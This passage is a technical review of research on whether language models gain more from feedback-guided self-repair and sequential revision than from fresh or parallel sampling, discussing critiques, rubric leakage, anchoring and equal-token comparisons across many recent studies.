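Both papers are single-author preprints that cover short functions written by models with at most 7 billion parameters. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports better results for repair with larger models. On HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B reached 93.3% with a first attempt and up to four repairs, compared with 90.9% for five fresh samples. Llama 4 Scout reached 89.6% with repair and 86.0% with fresh samples, while Qwen3 32B scored the same with both. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh samples, at 79.9% compared with 76.8% for repair.

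These gaps are four to six problems out of 164. Repair also ran at temperature 0, which may produce better first drafts, while resampling ran at 0.8. Repair stopped at the first success, but resampling drew all five samples for every problem, which weakens Arimbur's conclusion that repair always uses fewer tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, resampling used 231,000 tokens and repair used 112,000. If resampling had needed only as many attempts as repair did, it would have used about 66,000.

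A study of robot control suggests that the problem may be the failed program rather than the advice. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm, and gave it up to five retries on 252 failures. Blind resampling recovered 68.3%. Short instructions chosen to match the failure, such as a reminder to grasp an object before lifting it, raised this to 85.3% when the prompt left out the failed program. When the prompt included the program and asked for an edit, the figure was 21.4%. (The wording of the request changed too, so the program may not deserve all the blame.)

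The instructions didn't need to match the failure. Instructions drawn from a different failure on the same task recovered 86.1%, and so did one fixed set per task. In a separate test, giving the fixed set from the start, along with a reworded request, raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback may therefore come from clearer instructions that could have been in the original prompt. A fair test of feedback should also include a control that gives those instructions from the start.

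### Coding agents

Many evaluations of strong agents still don't compare feedback with resampling. In *ExecCritic* (2026), feedback from generated tests raised GPT-5.6's success on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%, and feedback from the benchmark's own tests raised it to 89.7%. The 81.5% baseline is an attempt without tests, so these gains include any improvement that another attempt without feedback would have produced.

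Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, studied feedback within a single attempt. They barred Claude Code and Codex from running tests or project code on 200 software issues, and the success rate fell by only 1.25 percentage points, which could be chance. Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens under this rule, so two attempts without running code would use fewer tokens than one attempt with it allowed. That saving is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt.

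The closest match to the small-model experiments is *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4, two OpenAI models from March 2026, tried to repair real bugs in Python projects. After each failure, the agent started again from the original files. In one experiment, its new prompt contained either nothing extra, a notice that the last attempt had failed, a shortened transcript of that attempt, or a lesson the model had written about it.

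| Added to the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini (156 failures) | GPT-5.4 (85 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 48% |
| Notice of failure | 31% | 41% |
| Transcript | 43% | 58% |
| Written lesson | 37% | 47% |

The transcript came out ahead with both models, whereas Verma found the opposite for failed programs with 1.5B and 3B models. The evidence is still weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the transcript's lead over the notice was significant, but its lead over a plain retry in the main experiment, which covered 181 failures, was 9.4 points with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +18.9, which includes zero. For GPT-5.4, the interval was about twice as wide.

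The transcript may have helped by making the agent more likely to edit a file at all. In the main experiment, 31% of plain retries ended without a change to any source file, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript. Among retries that edited the right file, the success rates were nearly equal, at 44% and 46%. Ye and colleagues allowed only eight actions per attempt, and an agent allowed more might end without an edit less often even without the transcript.

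Some of the extra repairs also broke other code. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 11 of the 71 successful retries with a transcript failed a test that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of the 54 successful retries without one. Excluding these repairs reduced the advantage of including a transcript from 9.4 to 5.0 percentage points. A transcript also raised the cost of a retry by about a fifth, so the advantage would be even smaller at equal cost.

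Stronger agents are also susceptible to anchoring. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gave five recent agents, including one based on GPT-6 Sol, tasks that another agent had already attempted and failed. Each agent started with the failed work in place and wasn't told that it had failed. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when the same agents started from scratch.

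The inherited work passed a median of 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet in 59 to 88% of the unsuccessful runs, exactly the same tests were still failing at the end, even though the agents could pass most of them when starting from scratch. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that the agents used the existing work as a guide to what remained instead of checking it against the request. A notice that the work had failed might have prevented some of this, but the experiment didn't include one.

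Agents can also get stuck on their own mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined failed runs of command-line coding agents and attributed 39% of the wasted work to repeated attempts to fix the wrong cause.

A restart can still keep part of the failed attempt. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a monitor stops runs that seem likely to fail. Long summaries of the stopped run tended to make the next attempt repeat the same faulty reasoning. The method that beat a completely fresh start left the earlier reasoning out of the prompt and kept only the code changes, which the new attempt could use or discard.

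## When does detailed feedback help, and why do models fail to use it?

GPT-4 scored 27 points higher on Blocksworld when it received error messages than when it was told only that its answer was wrong, but test output barely helped the small code models in Verma's experiments. A plausible rule is that a critique helps when it contains information the generator lacks and couldn't easily find by guessing. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this rule, though they also show that models often fail to use good feedback. In most of these experiments the critic had seen the correct answer or the grading criteria, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on unsolved problems.

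### What a critique can add to a verdict

A critique that names a requirement missing from the prompt saves many attempts when the generator would rarely meet that requirement by luck, but very few when it often would. If a fresh attempt meets the requirement with probability r, guessing takes 1/r attempts on average, which is 2 if r is 50% and 100 if r is 1%. If the generator follows the critique, the second attempt succeeds in either case.

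Telling a model only that its answer is wrong gives it the least information on problems it rarely solves, where guessing takes the most attempts. If the answer had probability p of being right, learning that it is wrong provides −log₂(1 − p) bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. That is one bit when p is 50% but only 0.07 bits when p is 5%, because the answer was almost certain to be wrong anyway.

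Feedback can also help just by showing which parts of an answer to keep. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a fresh attempt meets each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. A single attempt meets all ten only 2.8% of the time, and at least one of five fresh attempts does 13% of the time. If the feedback lists the failed requirements without explaining how to fix them, and the generator retries only those, with the same 70% chance for each, it meets all ten within five attempts 98% of the time.

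New information doesn't always help, however. When GPT-4 coloured graphs, pointing out an edge that joined two nodes of the same colour didn't raise its score, although it was poor at finding such edges itself. The information also has to narrow the search for a solution.

### Critics with and without the grading criteria

The clearest test of the hypothesis comes from Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, who propose a counterpart to pass@k for models that receive feedback. In pass@k, every attempt starts from the same prompt x. Seq@K is the probability of success within K attempts when attempt t starts from x and the history

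H = (Y₁, F₁), …, (Yₜ₋₁, Fₜ₋₁)

where each Y is an earlier attempt and each F is the feedback on it. The loop stops at the first success. A Seq@5 score means little unless it comes with a description of the feedback, which can be a bare verdict, the raw output of a checker or a critique from a language model.

One of their benchmarks, CLBench DKR, tests reasoning with specialist knowledge. In one task, the model has to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. A rubric (a list of grading criteria) decides whether an answer passes, and the answer must satisfy all of it. Yen and colleagues took the criteria that a model's first attempt had failed and measured how many of them its best later attempt met. The results pool five models with 30 tasks each:

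| What the model receives before a retry | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and a bare verdict | 34.4% |
| Critique from a critic who can't see the rubric | 36.8% |
| Critique from a critic who can see the rubric | 73.8% |

Critiques written without the rubric helped no more than another independent attempt. With the rubric, the repair rate doubled and was between 70% and 77% for each of the five models. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the improvement can't be due to a more capable critic, because each model wrote its own rubric-based critiques. For the other three models, GPT-5.2 wrote critiques that only asked pointed questions and gave no instructions, and these worked about as well.

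Rubric-based critiques also greatly increased the share of whole tasks solved. On the 28 tasks that six models had in common, the models solved at most 14% in five independent attempts, but between 25% and 50% in five attempts with critiques.

### When "wrong" is enough

Yen and colleagues also tested four models on MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, in which a model writes a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts, averaged over three runs. "Verdict" means the model saw its earlier programs and a message that they had failed hidden tests. "Tests" means it saw up to two failed tests per attempt, with expected and actual outputs.

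| Model | MBPP Pro: fresh | Verdict | Tests | HumanEval Pro: fresh | Verdict | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Sonnet gained 17 and 26 points from the bare verdict, while DeepSeek and Qwen moved by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues attribute this difference to Sonnet's ability to work out for itself why its code failed.

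This seems to count against the hypothesis, since a bare verdict usually contains little information, but Sonnet's fresh attempts may all have rested on the same wrong assumption. Sonnet solved only 35.8% of the HumanEval Pro tasks in five fresh attempts, and nearly all of the tasks once it could see failed tests. The tasks ask for short functions, so Sonnet probably could write them but didn't know what the tests expected. Yen and colleagues had already removed 15 of the original 100 tasks because the tests called a function that the prompt never named, and they note that other defects may remain.

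If a model always interprets an ambiguous prompt the same way, a rejection casts doubt on that interpretation. A strong model can then identify the next most likely one, but a weaker model perhaps can't. Fresh attempts lack this information because the model doesn't see the rejection. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it would account for both the large gain and its absence in the weaker models.

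How well a model uses feedback also matters when choosing one. On HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst of the four models was 11 points with fresh attempts but 52 points when they were shown failed tests. Yen and colleagues simulated a user who picks a model based on ten sample tasks, then runs it with test feedback on new ones. The average success rate was 70.8% when the user picked by pass@5 and 96.8% when the user picked by Seq@3.

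Gains from resampling may be a poor predictor of gains from feedback. Yen and colleagues compared how much attempts two to five raised scores with resampling and with feedback, across 26 combinations of model and non-coding benchmark. The rank correlation between the two gains was −0.08. This evidence is limited because the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31 and resampling added nothing in 11 of the 26 cases. On one benchmark, every model scored between 93% and 100% with feedback, so each model's gain mostly reflected how low its starting score was. A strong link between the two gains seems unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

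### Ten rounds of good feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to give the model being tested, the solver, feedback so good that any remaining failure would be due to the solver. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. When the solver answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without stating the answer, and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues compared this feedback with right-or-wrong verdicts alone and with explanations that the solver wrote itself after seeing the correct answer.

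On AIME 2024, GPT-4.1 mini's feedback beat verdicts alone by 33.3 points for Llama-4-Scout and by 26.7 points for two other Llama models. On GPQA, the gains were 6.6 to 13.1 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 33.3 points is ten problems. The Llama models also ran at temperature 0 with no blind resampling control, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the explanations and how much from getting the models to change their answers at all.

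The GPQA results suggest that repetition was a problem. Each question has four options, yet Llama-4-Maverick had solved only about 86% of the questions after ten rounds of bare verdicts. On other multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues saw models keep returning to the same one or two options, even after corrective feedback.

Even with the best feedback, every model fell short of its target accuracy, which Jiang and colleagues define as the score it would reach if it used all the good feedback it received. The best models ended 15 to 25 points below their targets on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

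These targets depend on a judgement about what caused each remaining error. OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved, and attributed 63 to 100% of the failures to the solver, depending on the task and the version. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. But some "resistance" may be a reasonable response to weak feedback. In one printed example, Llama-4-Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback tells it to look for the specific cereal that came first, but gives no evidence against wheat, and the model answers wheat again. The feedback did very little more than reject the answer, although that should have been enough to make the model try another option.

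Jiang and colleagues looked for reasons why models fail to use feedback and mostly found none. Models were no more resistant to feedback on questions about well-known people and things, as measured by Wikipedia page views, than on questions about obscure ones. Harder arithmetic didn't make them more resistant either, since Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The problems that remained unsolved also differed between models. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of three Llama models never solved, all three failed on only 2, partly because the best of the three left few questions unsolved.

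Overconfidence is the exception, although Jiang and colleagues ruled it out in an early version of the paper because the average probability a model gave to the words of its first answer didn't predict whether it would improve. In the version published at NeurIPS, they report that confidence does predict resistance when measured by semantic entropy, which is how much the meanings of several sampled answers to the same question vary. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is confident in this sense, and it will also fail under blind resampling. Some of what looks like resistance to feedback may therefore be the same difficulty that makes repeated sampling fail.

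Forcing more variety helped somewhat. Raising the temperature after each round made little difference. Sampling 25 answers in each round and discarding those that had already failed worked better, but it still didn't bring any model up to its target.

### Errors that a model can find without help

If the value of feedback depends on what the generator lacks, the same message should help a weak model more than a strong one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, ran an experiment that shows this. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions and had a language model plant errors in them, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Two other models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without simulated feedback from a user. The table shows how often they fixed the planted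 error:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Full feedback added 9 points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen, but Gemini had far fewer errors left to fix. Assuming feedback never stopped a model from fixing an error it would have found alone, Gemini fixed about 68% of its remaining errors with full feedback, and Qwen fixed about 62%. Qwen, the smaller model, gained more because it had missed more errors, not because it used the feedback better.

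Don-Yehiya and colleagues found similar gains with complaints from real conversations, where the success rate rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. This evidence is weaker because success meant addressing the user's complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. The language model that judged success also agreed with a human annotator only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 on the planted errors.

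An evaluation can underrate feedback if its judge lacks the same information the generator lacked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where Gemini 3 Flash fixed a planted error only with feedback, and asked the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the corrected and uncorrected answers. It preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found an even sharper contrast between guided and unguided revision. The benchmark has about 1,000 problems from 11 fields and grades each answer against a checklist. After revising without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3%, a gain of only 1.8 points, and GPT-5 reached 29.1%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When models were told what was missing, the proprietary and large open models came close to a perfect score within five turns.

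Unguided revision sometimes helps. The project page for *RefineBench* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 improved its own answers on AIME problems. A model can recheck a calculation without guidance, but it needs to see a checklist to check its answer against it.

### Does the critic give away the answer?

*RefineBench* uses each checklist item both to grade answers and to give feedback. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can add what they are told is missing, but are much weaker evidence that an explanation helps a model reason.

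The same objection applies to the rubric-based critiques in Seq@K. In one task, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a user on a men's netball team asks for a chest-training plan. The rubric requires the model to refuse and to state explicitly that the user's gender is the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at once but failed because it gave the netball team as its reason. A model could reason well and still not guess which wording the grader requires.

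As a control, Yen and colleagues included a critic that couldn't see the rubric. Its feedback repaired 36.8% of failed criteria, compared with 36.5% for independent retries, so nearly all of the gain must have come from the rubric. Another useful control, missing from their four conditions, would be to put the rubric in the original prompt and draw fresh attempts. In Aphale and Singh's robot experiments, instructions given from the start produced much of the apparent benefit of feedback.

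Jiang and colleagues tried to keep feedback from revealing the final answer by masking it wherever a pattern-matching program found it. For multiple-choice questions they masked the letter of the correct option, and for ordinary multiplication they also masked the partial products. This stops a model from copying the answer, but a worked solution without its last line still gives the model most of the steps, and an explanation of why three of four options are wrong reveals the correct one. The gains on AIME therefore combine the effects of explanation and of partial solutions.

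A leak doesn't guarantee success, though. In a second multiplication task, Jiang and colleagues used base-16 numbers and left the partial products visible, so the models had little more to do than add. No model scored above 20% after ten rounds.

In their coding experiments, Yen and colleagues graded the model's next attempt on the same tests they had shown it. Their prompt told the model to fix the general logic and not to hard-code the cases it had seen, but they did not use separate tests to check whether it had followed this instruction. İşcan did use separate tests and found that feedback performed only as well as blind resampling, although with much smaller models.

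Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested weaker messages. Those that said what was wrong without giving the fix produced about two-thirds of the full gain for Gemini and half of it for Qwen, so the models weren't merely copying in a correction. This check is only partial, though, because the critic had planted the error and so knew where it was.

Whether this kind of leakage is a flaw depends on the use. Someone who asks for a document usually knows what they want from it, and Yen and colleagues argue that critics with privileged information reflect this situation. Their results are a reasonable guide to how well a model will serve an informed user, but a poor guide to what an AI critic can contribute to an open research problem, where nobody has the rubric.

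Some critiques help without any privileged information. The Blocksworld checker only simulates the proposed plan and has no access to a solution, so leakage can't explain why its error messages helped. Tools can also help a critic without leaking the answer. In *VerifiAgent*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) had GPT-4o check its own answers with a Python interpreter, a logic solver and a search engine, but no answer key. When the checker marked an answer as incorrect, GPT-4o wrote a new solution. The last row of the table shows the results when GPT-4o instead drew fresh answers until the same checker accepted one, up to a limit.

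| Method | MATH | Logic (ProverQA) | Commonsense (StrategyQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 69.4% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| New solution after a verdict | 69.7% | 76.0% | 84.3% |
| With the reason for the error | 74.9% | 77.0% | 85.6% |
| With a suggested fix as well | 73.4% | 77.6% | 86.0% |
| Fresh answers until accepted | 74.0% | 77.3% | 86.0% |

Giving the model the reason for its error added 5 points on MATH, and 1.0 and 1.3 points on the other two sets. But sampling fresh answers with the same checker did about as well as the best feedback, and needed only 1.3 to 1.6 answers per question on average.

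### How revisions go wrong

The simplest failure is to resubmit the same answer, an extreme form of anchoring. In Yen and colleagues' coding experiments, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

On one of the defective HumanEval Pro tasks, Qwen correctly identified a naming mismatch from the feedback but never changed its code to match. The tests called a function named any_account_below_zero, a name that appeared only in the feedback. Sonnet renamed its function on the second attempt and passed. Qwen resubmitted its original program on its second and third attempts. Its fourth attempt described the mismatch and attributed it to a copy-paste error in the problem, but kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first.

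Other revisions change the wrong thing. In one instruction-following task, the model plays an adviser on side jobs who must decline unrelated questions, and the user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered and received feedback that it should have declined. In each revision it kept arguing that painting still matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then commissions. All five attempts failed because none declined the question.

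To see how common such failures are, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It labeled 22% as addressing none of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 44% as addressing all of it. A second Claude model agreed with these labels on 80% of a sample, but less often on the domain-knowledge tasks. No human checked the labels, and Claude models wrote some of the revisions. The count excludes 131 revisions whose feedback contained no valid request, so bad feedback was a separate problem.

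A revision can address every point in the feedback and still fail because it breaks something that had passed before. On the podcast task, GPT-5.2 failed four, three, two, one and one of the 18 requirements over five attempts. The last two attempts failed different requirements because, in fixing its language about groups of people, GPT-5.2 proposed rewrites of material that it should have escalated, according to the grader. Yen and colleagues found this pattern more often on tasks with many criteria than in coding.

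A small risk of damage adds up quickly on such tasks. Suppose a revision fixes the one remaining fault but has a 3% chance of breaking each of the 17 other requirements. All 17 then remain satisfied only 60% of the time (0.97¹⁷). The earlier example with ten requirements reached 98% because it assumed that revisions broke nothing.

A model is probably more likely to break something when revising if it can't see its earlier attempts. When Yen and colleagues replaced those attempts in the prompt with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 6.1 points on the domain-knowledge tasks, but hardly changed in coding. A summary takes less compute to process than a long history, but it can drop details that the next revision needs to preserve.

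## At equal token cost, is it better to revise in sequence or sample in parallel?

Without test results, hints or grading criteria, a model can still use extra tokens to sample independent answers in parallel or to revise its earlier answers in sequence. Controlled comparisons conflict on which is better. Parallel sampling usually does better when the prompt only asks the model to recheck its answer. The strongest evidence for revision comes from a system in which the model is trained to judge its own answers, and those judgments determine whether it keeps revising.

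*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found parallel sampling better in mathematics and programming. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) found the same for small models on mathematics. However, *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reported that revising in sequence was better in 43 of 45 comparisons. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) also found revision better, with a model the team had trained to judge its own programs.

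| Study | Models | Tasks | Held equal | Choice of final answer | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Gemini 2.5 | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | Number of answers (up to 8) | Parallel: majority vote or most tests passed. Sequence: last answer | Parallel |
| Mirzaei | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | Tokens written (about 1,200 to 3,500) | Parallel: majority vote. Sequence: last answer | Parallel |
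| Sharma and Chopra | GPT-OSS, Qwen3, Kimi-K2 | AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA-Diamond | Token limit (12,288 to 36,864) | A vote on both sides | Sequence |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seed-OSS-36B with extra training | AetherCode (programming contests) | Average tokens (e.g. 160,000) | Most favourable verdicts from the model itself | Sequence |

### Why later answers resemble earlier ones

In Gu and colleagues' sequential runs, a model answered the same question eight times, seeing either all its earlier answers or only the latest. Showing only the latest worked slightly better. On AIME, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems, which sometimes made the Qwen3 models less accurate over the rounds.

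Parallel sampling used a vote to choose its answer, so the researchers also applied a vote to the sequential runs. This brought no improvement on AIME. Even when a perfect verifier picked from each set of answers, parallel sampling kept or extended its lead, so the sequences must have contained a correct answer less often. In programming, choosing by test results narrowed the gap, because some sequences had replaced a correct program with a wrong one.

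Long prompts weren't the cause either. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming problems with a normal prompt and 63.2% after about 32,000 tokens of unrelated code. Counting the best of eight answers, it solved 77.8% in both cases.

The remaining explanation was reduced exploration. Gu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when they were sampled in parallel and 0.96 when they were revised in sequence. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B answered 147 instead of the correct 735 in both the seventh and eighth rounds, with nearly the same argument. This is the anchoring seen in code repair. The similarity scores are only moderate evidence, because a model that has found the right answer should repeat it.

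In another experiment, the researchers put Gemini's earlier programs into the prompt and then drew several new ones in parallel. A single new program was more likely to be right than one from a clean prompt, but the best of several was worse than the best of several from a clean prompt. Earlier answers can therefore help the next attempt but make a set of attempts less useful, because the attempts vary less.

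None of this compares the methods at equal token counts. With many earlier answers in the prompt, models generated under 2,000 thinking tokens on average, so eight revisions used fewer tokens than eight fresh answers. The saved tokens could go toward more rounds, but these might not help much. On programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed flat over the rounds when the prompt included its full history.

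### Revisions that change nothing

Mirzaei did match the number of tokens written. The main sequential method was Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. With the 7B model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below majority voting on GSM8K (95% interval 0.9 to 6.9) and 6.3 points below on MATH-500 (2.0 to 11.1).

In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine solved the same share of problems as a single answer but used about five to six times as many tokens. The revisions either left the answers alone or broke as many as they fixed. The gaps between revision and voting are less certain, since each benchmark had only 150 questions. A limit of 1,024 tokens per reply also cut off some solutions, which hurts sequential revision more than voting. When Mirzaei kept only the MATH-500 questions that every method had answered, the gap for the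 7B model fell to 4.5 points and was no longer significant.

In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first revisions on MATH-500 were identical to the original, word for word. The prompt had asked for an exact copy if nothing needed correction, so this isn't necessarily anchoring, but it does show how quickly revision can stop producing changes. Revision raised the accuracy of individual answers by only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

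Whether revision beats a single answer depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

(1 − p)r − pd

where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that become right and d is the share of right answers that become wrong. Revision helps if p is below r/(r + d). Suppose it repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, so that the threshold is 80%. A model that starts at 70% gains 2.5 points, and one that starts at 90% loses 2.5.

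In their own tests, Yang and colleagues had two recent models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B, criticise and revise each answer once. Across 60 hard mathematics problems per model, this gained two right answers, one of them by filling in an empty reply, and lost one. On tasks in simulated apps, where actions can't be undone, the DeepSeek model completed 55 of 160 tasks when it reviewed its progress every two steps and 78 when it didn't.

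### When each answer has a length limit

Sharma and Chopra compared three, six or nine parallel answers with the same number of sequential revision steps, and limited each answer or step to 4,096 tokens. Revision won 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. Its largest lead was 46.7 points on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of the problems with six steps and 30.0% with six parallel answers.

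The length limit probably explains much of this. A solution to a competition problem can easily need more than 4,096 tokens. A parallel answer that runs out of tokens never reaches a result, and the study left invalid answers out of the vote. A sequential run gets another 4,096 tokens and a prompt that begins "Wait, continue your analysis", so it can finish the solution it started. Averaged over all models and numbers of steps, revision led by about 19 points on the two AIME sets but by only 4.5 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, which probably need shorter solutions. A fairer test would also include fewer but longer parallel answers, such as two of 12,288 tokens against six steps of 4,096.

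The study also reports conflicting figures. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six steps, its main results give 66.7%, but its comparison of voting rules gives at most 56.7%, which is no better than the parallel score.

A separate experiment tested Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond with total budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question, using budget forcing to make the model use its full allowance. Sequential revision beat parallel sampling by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the standard error of each gap is about 4.8 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. No single gap is conclusive, and their agreement adds limited evidence because every budget used the same questions. In the main experiment, revision's lead with the same model and benchmark was 7.6 points at 12,288 tokens but 2.1 points at both 24,576 and 36,864. The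 advantage may therefore fade as parallel sampling gets enough tokens for more complete answers.

The voting rule doesn't explain why revision did better. Sharma and Chopra favoured inverse-entropy voting, which weights each answer by 1/H, where H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the answer. Answers the model wrote with less uncertainty therefore count more. In sequential runs, a simple majority did as well as the best rule in 83% of configurations. In the six parallel comparisons, inverse-entropy voting added 0.5 to 3.4 points. Rules that gave most weight to early steps did worst, as expected if later steps correct mistakes or complete unfinished work.

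### Training a model to judge and revise

Zhang and colleagues built a system for programming contests in which the model's own verdicts control the revision. The model writes a program, then judges it in eight separate queries, each returning a verdict and a reason. If all eight verdicts are favourable, revision stops. Otherwise the system picks one unfavourable verdict at random and gives it to the model with the program, and the model writes a new version. This process, called a thread, can run for up to 16 rounds, and the full system runs 16 threads independently.

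The system submits the program with the most favourable verdicts from any thread or round. It breaks ties in favour of earlier rounds, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to spoil a correct program. Majority voting wouldn't work, since two correct programs can look completely different.

The researchers first trained the model to judge programs. They labeled about 160,000 candidate programs as right or wrong by running unit tests, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The true positive rate stayed at about 0.96, while precision rose from about 0.78 to 0.89, so for every 100 right programs the model accepted, it accepted about 12 wrong ones, down from about 28.

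Together with the reported overall accuracy of 0.89, that precision implies that about 69% of the programs in the verifier's training were correct and that the verifier still accepted roughly a quarter of the incorrect ones. These estimates are based on rounded figures. If only a third of programs were correct, the same error rates would give a precision of about 64%. Requiring eight favourable verdicts makes the check stricter.

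Learning to judge also made the model better at writing programs. After further training on writing them, it solved about 38% of problems in one attempt, compared with 33% for a model not trained on verdicts.

In a final version, Zhang and colleagues started again from the trained judge and trained it on the whole loop. They rewarded each program that passed the tests and each correct verdict. To save compute, they trained with one verdict per round instead of eight. They measured each reward against the average for the same step, because writing a correct program and judging one have different success rates. Pooling all the rewards instead led to a final accuracy of about 51%, compared with 61%, but they tested the pooled version only up to 8 threads of 8 rounds.

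The finished system doesn't run any tests when it solves a problem. Its results on the 456 AetherCode problems were:

| Method | Average tokens per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel answers | 160,000 | 45% |
| Revision in one thread | 160,000 | 49% |
| Revision in one thread, at its plateau | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads of up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

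GPT-5 with high reasoning solved about 46%. Revision beat parallel sampling by 4 points, which is only about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the two runs as separate samples, but revision was ahead at every budget tested.

### What made revision work here?

Training the model to revise was probably not the main reason. The researchers also ran the system with a model trained to write and judge programs separately, but not to revise them. It reached about 60%, compared with 61% for the model trained on the whole loop. Whole-loop training lowered single-answer accuracy from 38% to 34%, and the model trained that way caught up only at around 2 million tokens per problem.

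The verdicts between rounds are a more likely explanation. They can supply a specific counterexample, and they protect right answers because a thread stops once all eight verdicts are favourable. This protection lowers d in Yang and colleagues' formula. A result from Gu and colleagues also supports this explanation. When they put errors from hidden tests into the prompt, revision caught up with parallel sampling for two of three models.

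Some of the single thread's 4-point lead could come from stopping early rather than from revision. A single thread stops on problems that look solved, which leaves more of the average budget for the rest, whereas the parallel version drew the same number of answers for every problem. The comparison lacks a control that resamples blindly until the verifier accepts a program. In Han and colleagues' experiments, that method did about as well as the best feedback.

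The token counts are also hard to reconcile. Verdicts averaged about 10,000 tokens after the verifier training, so two programs with eight verdicts each would need about 280,000 tokens, not 160,000. Either the final model's verdicts were much shorter or the count leaves some out. Both methods used eight verdicts per program, so the discrepancy may not change which one performs better, but it makes the budgets uncertain.

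### Combining the two

Revision within one thread stopped improving the score at about 55%, and adding threads raised it to 61%. New threads can start from different ideas, which a single sequence rarely explores.

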